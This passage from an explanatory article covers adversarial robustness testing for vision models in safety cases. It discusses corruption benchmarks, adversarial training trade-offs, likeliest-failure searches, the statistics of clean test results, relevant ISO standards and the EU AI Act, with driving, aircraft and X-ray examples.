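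Measurements on real images also give mixed results. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, tested a small network on 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs in 14 classes. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used five sets of medical images and averaged over corruptions such as noise, blur and compression.

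| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strongest contrast change | 85.7% | 55.3% |
| Traffic signs, heaviest rain | 57.9% | 54.0% |
| Tissue slides, average over corruptions | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, average over corruptions | 27.7% | 60.9% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised average accuracy across all corruptions and helped most with noise and blur, but it made the network much worse in heavy fog and at low contrast. A likely reason is that fog shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, and adversarial training teaches the network to ignore small differences. Training on random noise had the same drawback. It raised an ImageNet network's accuracy in noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered it in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%.

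The medical results are the strongest evidence in favour of adversarial training. It improved accuracy on corrupted images in four of the five sets, although it lowered accuracy on clean ones by 2 to 12 points. Mouton and colleagues did not compare it with training directly on the corruptions, which might have helped more. Accuracy on one type of corruption could also have fallen even where the average rose, as happened on CIFAR-10.

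For the traffic signs, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tried a version of adversarial training that searches over weather. A generator adds realistic rain or snow to a clean picture, and a few numbers control how the weather looks. The search takes gradient steps on those numbers to raise the loss, as ordinary adversarial training does with δ.

After training on moderate rain with settings chosen by the search, the network got 70.2% of signs right in the heaviest rain, compared with 66.1% when the settings were random. So about two-thirds of the gain over ordinary training came from showing the network realistic rain, and the search added the rest. In heavy snow, the search made no significant difference. The generator had a large advantage over pixel perturbations because it had learned from examples of the weather. A developer who knows that rain is a danger should use that knowledge directly.

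Training on generic image variety is a poor substitute for training on the specific conditions a model will face. A model trained with AugMix, which mixes standard image edits, scored only 29.7% in the heaviest rain. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that training on blurred images hardly changed accuracy on noisy ones, and vice versa. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), larger training sets protected models against unusual artistic styles much more than against noise, blur and weather.

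Barely visible changes can cause errors even when no attacker chose them. One of Ford's ImageNet networks classified 57% of images correctly in strong noise, but only 10% after JPEG compression of the noisy images, a difference people can hardly see.

### Does the model use features that people do not?

When a hidden change reverses a model's answer, the model must have been relying on something that people don't notice. Mouton and colleagues tested whether such features carry real information about medical images:

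1. They trained a network on the original images.
2. For each image it got right, they chose another class at random and used PGD to find a change of at most 4/255 that produced that class.
3. They gave the altered image the wrong label that the network now assigned to it.
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

To a specialist, the new training set would look like ordinary scans with random labels. Yet the new networks scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on a pneumonia test, where guessing gives 50%, so the hidden features help with diagnosis. The new networks mostly did badly on corrupted images, which suggests these features are the first to disappear when image quality drops.

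Searching for barely visible changes is thus a reasonable test for fragile cues, but it can miss cues that are visible and wrong. Suppose a bird classifier has two input features. The bird's shape, a, is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The background, b, is 1 for water and −1 for land, and it nearly always matches a. A model can classify birds using a alone or a + b.

| Score | ℓ1 margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin | Score for a waterbird on land |
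|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a + b | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |

Using the background widens the ℓ1 and ℓ2 margins, so training against those perturbations encourages a model to rely on it. The model then can't classify a waterbird on land. Using the background doesn't widen the ℓ∞ margin unless the background is the stronger signal. For example, if the background feature b were 2 or −2, a model using only the background would have an ℓ∞ margin of 2.

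This matches the general result of Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), who show in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that ℓ1 and ℓ2 adversarial training increases reliance on misleading cues, while ℓ∞ training does so only when those cues vary on a larger scale than the real ones. But Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that, on artificial data, ℓ∞ perturbations reduced reliance on a misleading cue if it matched the label only moderately often, or if the real feature was easy to learn. Adversarial training could either increase or reduce a real driving model's reliance on such cues, so a developer needs test scenes without the usual background.

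### When a model ignores too much

Hardening can also make a model miss changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied changes that alter an image's correct label but not the model's answer. Borji's unreadable images show a related failure, except that people can still read the images in the 2020 study and see something different in them.

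No simple norm separates changes that matter from those that don't. If a traffic light fills three by three pixels, turning it from pure red to pure green changes 18 color values by 1 each, which has an ℓ2 size of √18, or about 4.2. Faint grain of 8/255 over a whole 224-by-224 image has an ℓ2 size of 12.2. If a model's output stays the same under every change up to the grain's ℓ2 size, it must also stay the same when the light turns green.

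An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 excludes this case, since the light's pixels change by the full range, but ℓ∞ fails in other cases. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance with no such conflicts is as hard as the original classification problem, because a program with such a distance could label any image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

An experiment on handwritten digits tested whether changes within a set limit can alter the label people give an image. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it within the limit. Forty people then labelled the results. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37 of the 100 images. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit, which changed the label for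 88% of those digits.

One of the networks they tested was proven to keep the right label on at least 87% of test digits under any change up to 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the budget alters what the digit is.

On images that people had relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, an adversarially trained network 16%, and another robust design 8%. Agreement fell as the training budget grew. Adding small shifts and rotations to the training images helped, but models trained with large budgets still agreed less often than an ordinary one.

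A change of 0.4 is 102 steps out of 255, which is easy to see, so most of this evidence concerns budgets far above barely visible ones. However, Tramèr and colleagues found some of the same harm in models trained with budgets below 0.1, and Bartoldson's group found label-changing CIFAR-10 images that show 8/255 can already be too much for small pictures. A developer of driving systems can check for this harm by making small edits that should change the answer, such as switching a distant traffic light or adding a pedestrian a few pixels tall, and measuring how often the model's output changes.

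### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing, a method first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for the most probable way for a system to fail. It runs a simulator, choosing disturbances at each step, such as sensor noise or another driver's braking, and looks for the failed run whose disturbances have the highest combined probability.

The toy classifier shows how this differs from a minimum-norm search. Suppose that in normal use a varies with a standard deviation of 1 and b with a standard deviation of only 0.2. Starting from (2, 1):

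| Search | Change in a | Change in b | ℓ2 size | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | −0.60 | −0.80 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Likeliest change | −1.56 | −0.08 | 1.56 | About 980 |

The smallest change that causes a failure moves b by four standard deviations, which almost never happens. The most likely one is larger, but it moves a by about 1.5 standard deviations, which is common. A minimum-norm search and a search for the most likely failure would give the same answer if changes to a and b were independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The minimum-norm search is a worse substitute when some changes are much more common than others.

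Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, built a driving test that also takes likelihood into account. The tested model first drives through a recorded traffic scene, and the system saves its path. A second model, trained on real traffic, then proposes 32 paths for one of the other cars and gives each a probability. The system scores them by

probability × (earliness of collision)^w × smoothness

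and replays the scene with the highest-scoring path. Earliness is 1 for a collision at the first time step and shrinks by a fixed factor with each further step. An image generator draws realistic camera views as the scene unfolds, so the tested model can react. Geng and colleagues report that the scores of two driving models, UniAD and VAD, dropped sharply in these scenes.

The choice of w determines whether the test finds common failures or dramatic ones. Suppose one path has a probability of 20% and collides at step 10, another has a probability of 2% and collides at step 2, and both are equally smooth. If earliness falls by 10% per step and w is 1, the first path scores 0.077 and the second 0.018. If w is 3, the second scores higher, at 0.015 to 0.012, although it is ten times less likely. Some collisions may also be unavoidable for any driver, so a developer has to check whether a better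 decision existed before blaming the model.

A likeliest-failure search helps a developer decide what to fix first, because repairing a common failure prevents more accidents. The search depends on a good estimate of which situations are common. If the recorded traffic contains no overturned lorries, the search will treat them as almost impossible. It is also of little use against attackers, who choose rare inputs on purpose. A search for the least visible change needs no such estimate and no simulator, and it can run on every new version of a model. However, it doesn't measure how often the error will happen.

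A developer with limited test time and no specific reason to expect an attack should begin with recorded images of fog, rain, glare and unfamiliar places, which require no search. Most of the remaining time should go to looking for likely failures in closed-loop simulation. Searches for barely visible changes should get more time if outsiders could reach the camera signal, or if the vehicle relies on a monitor that such a change might evade.

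## What can a safety case claim from a search?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author starts with a broad claim, such as "this shuttle bus is acceptably safe on these streets at up to 30 km/h", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. The author also states the assumptions that link the evidence to the claims.

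A search for adversarial examples can support only a few narrow claims in a safety case. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at Bosch, 2020) lists nine concerns about perception networks in cars. Brittleness to altered inputs is one of them, and the others include training data that doesn't match the real world, poor labels and unreliable confidence scores.

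### Which claim does each kind of evidence support?

Suppose the shuttle detects pedestrians with a camera, and the safety case has to cover changes to the camera signal within an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A found example | The detector can fail on this image after a change of this size | How often this happens, and whether the shuttle would hit anyone |
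| A failed search | This search found no failure on this image within the budget | Whether another search would |
| A certified bound | No change below this size alters the decision on this image | The effect of larger changes, and the results on other images |
| A closed-loop test | The shuttle behaved safely in these runs | Its behaviour in other scenes and under other attacks |

If the search finds even one example, it disproves the claim that no change within the budget can hide a pedestrian, however many other images passed. The developer should replay the example on the shuttle's own software, because resizing or rounding the image may remove the effect, and then check whether the error matters for safety. Willers and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian 500 m away is very unlikely to affect safety at 30 km/h, yet common accuracy measures count it the same as missing someone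 directly in front of the car. With a one-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the shuttle stops from that speed in about 14 m, so misses around that distance deserve the most attention.

A failed search supports a much weaker claim, because later searches have often succeeded where earlier ones failed. Talluri notes that when AutoAttack's inventors retested more than 50 defended models, they measured lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. A newer search beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

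The safety case has to describe the search in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, including the kind of error it looked for. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht et al., 2019) distinguishes between perturbations that remove pedestrians from a model's output and those that make pedestrians look smaller and therefore farther away. A search for the first kind provides no evidence about the second.

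A certified bound holds against any search, but only if the verifier works correctly. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verifiers. A developer can look for such bugs by running a search inside the certified range. A single success there proves an error in the proof or the software. Certified bounds are also hard to obtain for a pedestrian detector. Assion and colleagues relied on searches in 2019 because proofs did not scale to object detection, and the recent verification results described earlier still concern small image classifiers.

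Closed-loop tests provide the most direct evidence about the vehicle, but they often consist of only a few runs. If the shuttle stops correctly in all ten runs of a scene, its true failure rate in that scene could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure.

Combining results for different sensors can also mislead if their failures are linked. If a camera and a radar each miss a pedestrian in 1% of attacked scenes, both miss in 0.01% of scenes when their failures are independent, but this could rise to 1% if one attack affects both sensors. The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), warns that a model with several types of input is not necessarily more robust, and that researchers have found efficient ways to attack several types at once.

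### What does a clean result on 1,000 images show?

Suppose the developer runs the search on 1,000 independent test images and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

A test that finds no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were above that limit, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For large tests, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of images, so a limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000 images.

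A failure here means the detector misses a pedestrian in the original image or in an altered version that the search finds. The 0.3% is therefore an upper limit on the share of images that *this search* can break. The share that some perturbation within the budget could break may be much larger, depending on how often the search finds an adversarial example when one exists.

| Search's success rate on breakable images | 100% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
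|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on breakable images | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% | 30% |

The test does not measure this success rate. A developer could estimate it on a small network, where exact verification finds every breakable image, but the estimate may not hold for a larger network. Certifying all 1,000 images would make the estimate unnecessary. The 0.3% would then be an upper limit on the share of images that the verifier cannot certify, whatever search an attacker uses.

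Even then, the figure applies only to images drawn in the same way as the test images. Willers and colleagues note that developers often record test data in sequences, so neighbouring frames look alike. If the 1,000 images consist of 20 frames from each of 50 drives, and all the frames from a drive pass or fail together, the test has only 50 independent results and the limit rises to 5.8%. Deliberately adding rare, dangerous scenes helps find failures, but the test then no longer estimates how often failures occur on ordinary drives.

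Choosing the best of many test results also makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose 20 versions of the detector all have a true failure rate of 0.3%, and the developer tests each on its own 1,000 images. Each version has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. If the developer reports only that version's result, the "95% confidence" is false. Reusing one set of images is a further problem, because developers gradually fit the model to those images.

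Several ordinary engineering changes make the 0.3% figure invalid:

- Retraining moves the decision boundary, so images that passed before may now fail.
- A new camera produces different images. Willers and colleagues add that small differences in mounting angle and the ageing of sensors can also matter.
- Compressing the model to run on the shuttle's computer reduces its numerical precision, which can make it less robust, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The test should use the compressed version.
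- An improved search may break images that passed. The old figure is still true of the old search, but it no longer supports a claim about safety.

Even a valid limit of 0.3% on breakable frames may be too high. At 20 frames per second, it allows up to 216 such frames per hour of driving. An error on most of these frames would be harmless on its own, but an attacker could choose those where an error would be dangerous.

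A search on a realistic model will probably find failures. The best CIFAR-10 networks fail on about a quarter of test images with a perturbation limit of 8/255. If a search finds 250 failures in 1,000 images, the safety case has to show that the rest of the vehicle can cope with the detector's errors. The developer can use those failures as starting points for closed-loop tests.

### What do rules and standards require?

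None of the main standards and rules sets a general pass mark for adversarial robustness, such as a minimum perturbation size or a maximum failure rate.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when a detector misses a pedestrian in low sun. Developers must identify the conditions that trigger such errors and set their own criteria for acceptable risk. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists the standard's annex on machine learning, Annex D.2, among the relevant automotive guidance. ISO 21448 does not cover cyberattacks, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. An adversarial example is therefore relevant to ISO 21448 if it reveals a weakness that ordinary conditions could also trigger, and to ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker could exploit it.

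ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this guidance to AI in vehicles. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too much and change too quickly for detailed requirements on reaching an acceptably low risk. The document instead sets out principles for a project-specific "assurance argument", essentially a safety case for the AI parts of the vehicle. It has sections on designing metrics and thresholds and on reapproving a model after retraining. In an August 2024 draft, ISO also listed "robust learning" among the safety measures for training.

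The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about assessing neural networks. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives an overview of existing methods. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, which include the proofs behind certified bounds. Part 3 will cover statistical methods. The series can help a developer justify how they obtained a figure, but it can't help them show that the figure is good enough.

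Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which has legal force, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and paragraph 5 covers attackers, requiring measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not explicitly require them to declare robust accuracy. It leaves measurement to future benchmarks, which the Commission must encourage.

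*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly separates non-adversarial robustness, which concerns accidental changes, often shifts in the data, from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate ones. A developer should provide separate evidence for the two paragraphs, because good results in fog do not show resistance to attack, or vice versa.

Article 15 will not apply directly to most cars. The Act leaves road vehicles and civil aircraft to their own product laws, although EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write new AI rules under those laws. The law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* that a July 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group. The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards that companies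 need to show compliance were not ready.

In NIST's voluntary taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing defences with strong adaptive attacks, and measuring accuracy and robustness together so that a gain in one does not hide a loss in the other. They do not recommend a level of acceptable risk, because that depends on the application. They say adversarial testing can make an attack too difficult for many would-be attackers, but organisations using AI for high-stakes tasks may need other safeguards too.

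| Document | Binding? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | No | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Published in December 2024; ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | No | Parts 1 and 2 published; ISO/IEC still listed part 3 as a draft in June |
| EU AI Act, *Article 15* | Yes, once it applies | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |
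| NIST taxonomy | No | The March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues is current |

### A collision-avoidance system for aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises whether to turn left, turn right or take no action. An experimental version replaces a very large lookup table with 45 small neural networks. Each network receives five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft and the speeds of both.

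In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested these networks with Reluplex, the verifier also used to measure the true margins of a digit classifier. They proved properties over whole ranges of inputs, for example that the networks they checked never advise "no action" when another aircraft is straight ahead, within a certain range of distances, and approaching. Such a proof doesn't depend on a sample of test inputs, so within that range it has none of the statistical uncertainty in the shuttle example. These proofs are much more practical with five inputs than with thousands of pixel values. An aircraft that finds the runway with a camera would have the same problems as the shuttle.

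Katz and colleagues also found an input for which a network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table. Retraining the network could correct the error, but the developer would then have to repeat the proofs.

Nobody looks at the five numbers in flight, so it doesn't matter whether a change is visible. The margin is still useful because engineers can compare it with the error of a real sensor. Suppose the advice becomes wrong if the measured direction is off by 1.5° one way, and the sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5°. About 0.13% of measurements would then be far enough off to make the advice wrong.

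An attacker would have to falsify the sensor data or the radio signals that report the other aircraft's position, and would have no reason to keep the change small. A second, independent sensor is therefore a better safeguard than resistance to tiny perturbations. A remote pilot may see the advice but have only seconds to question it. An error is also more serious than it is for the shuttle, because a mid-air collision can kill many people and most aircraft cannot stop when the software's output is uncertain. An unnecessary turn can also create a new conflict with other traffic.

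Vassilev and colleagues note that aviation has long used formal verification, but that its high cost mostly limits it to cases where regulations require it. Small networks with few inputs are the most promising candidates for formal verification.

### Software that reads chest X-rays

For software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, the independent unit is usually the patient, not the image. Suppose 1,000 X-rays come from 100 patients, ten each, and each patient's images all pass or all fail. A search that finds no failures then gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, instead of 0.3%. That limit no longer applies if the hospital buys a different scanner.

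Searching for faint perturbations is worthwhile even if an attack is unlikely. The hidden diagnostic features that Mouton and colleagues studied were mostly unreliable on degraded images, so an adversarial example may reveal a problem that a new scanner or stronger image compression could cause.

An attacker would need access to the image files, perhaps through the hospital's network, and might want to justify payment for unnecessary treatment. Digital signatures would reveal changes made after the scan, as they would for images from a car's camera.

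The human check can be much stronger in medical imaging than in a car. A doctor usually has minutes instead of seconds, can compare earlier images and can order another test. The doctor only has to notice the disease, which a faint perturbation leaves just as visible. But a safety case can rely on this check only if the doctor examines the image independently of the software. If the software moves X-rays it labels normal to the back of the queue, a doctor may see a missed case too late.

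Lost accuracy on ordinary images is a more immediate problem here. Suppose 500 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have pneumonia, and adversarial training lowers the share of cases detected by 2 to 12 percentage points, the range of accuracy losses that Mouton and colleagues measured. The software would miss 10 to 60 more cases, even with no attacks. A safety case for the hardened model would have to show that the benefits of hardening, including any improvement on poor images, outweigh those misses.

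Unlike cars and aircraft, many AI-based medical devices will have to meet Article 15 directly, starting on 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* describes this date as welcome extra time for their makers. Cooley adds that companies can keep selling a type of device that was lawfully on the market before its deadline, as long as the design doesn't materially change. A significant design change makes the full requirements apply to that device, so a company that retrains its network may need a new legal assessment as well as new test results.
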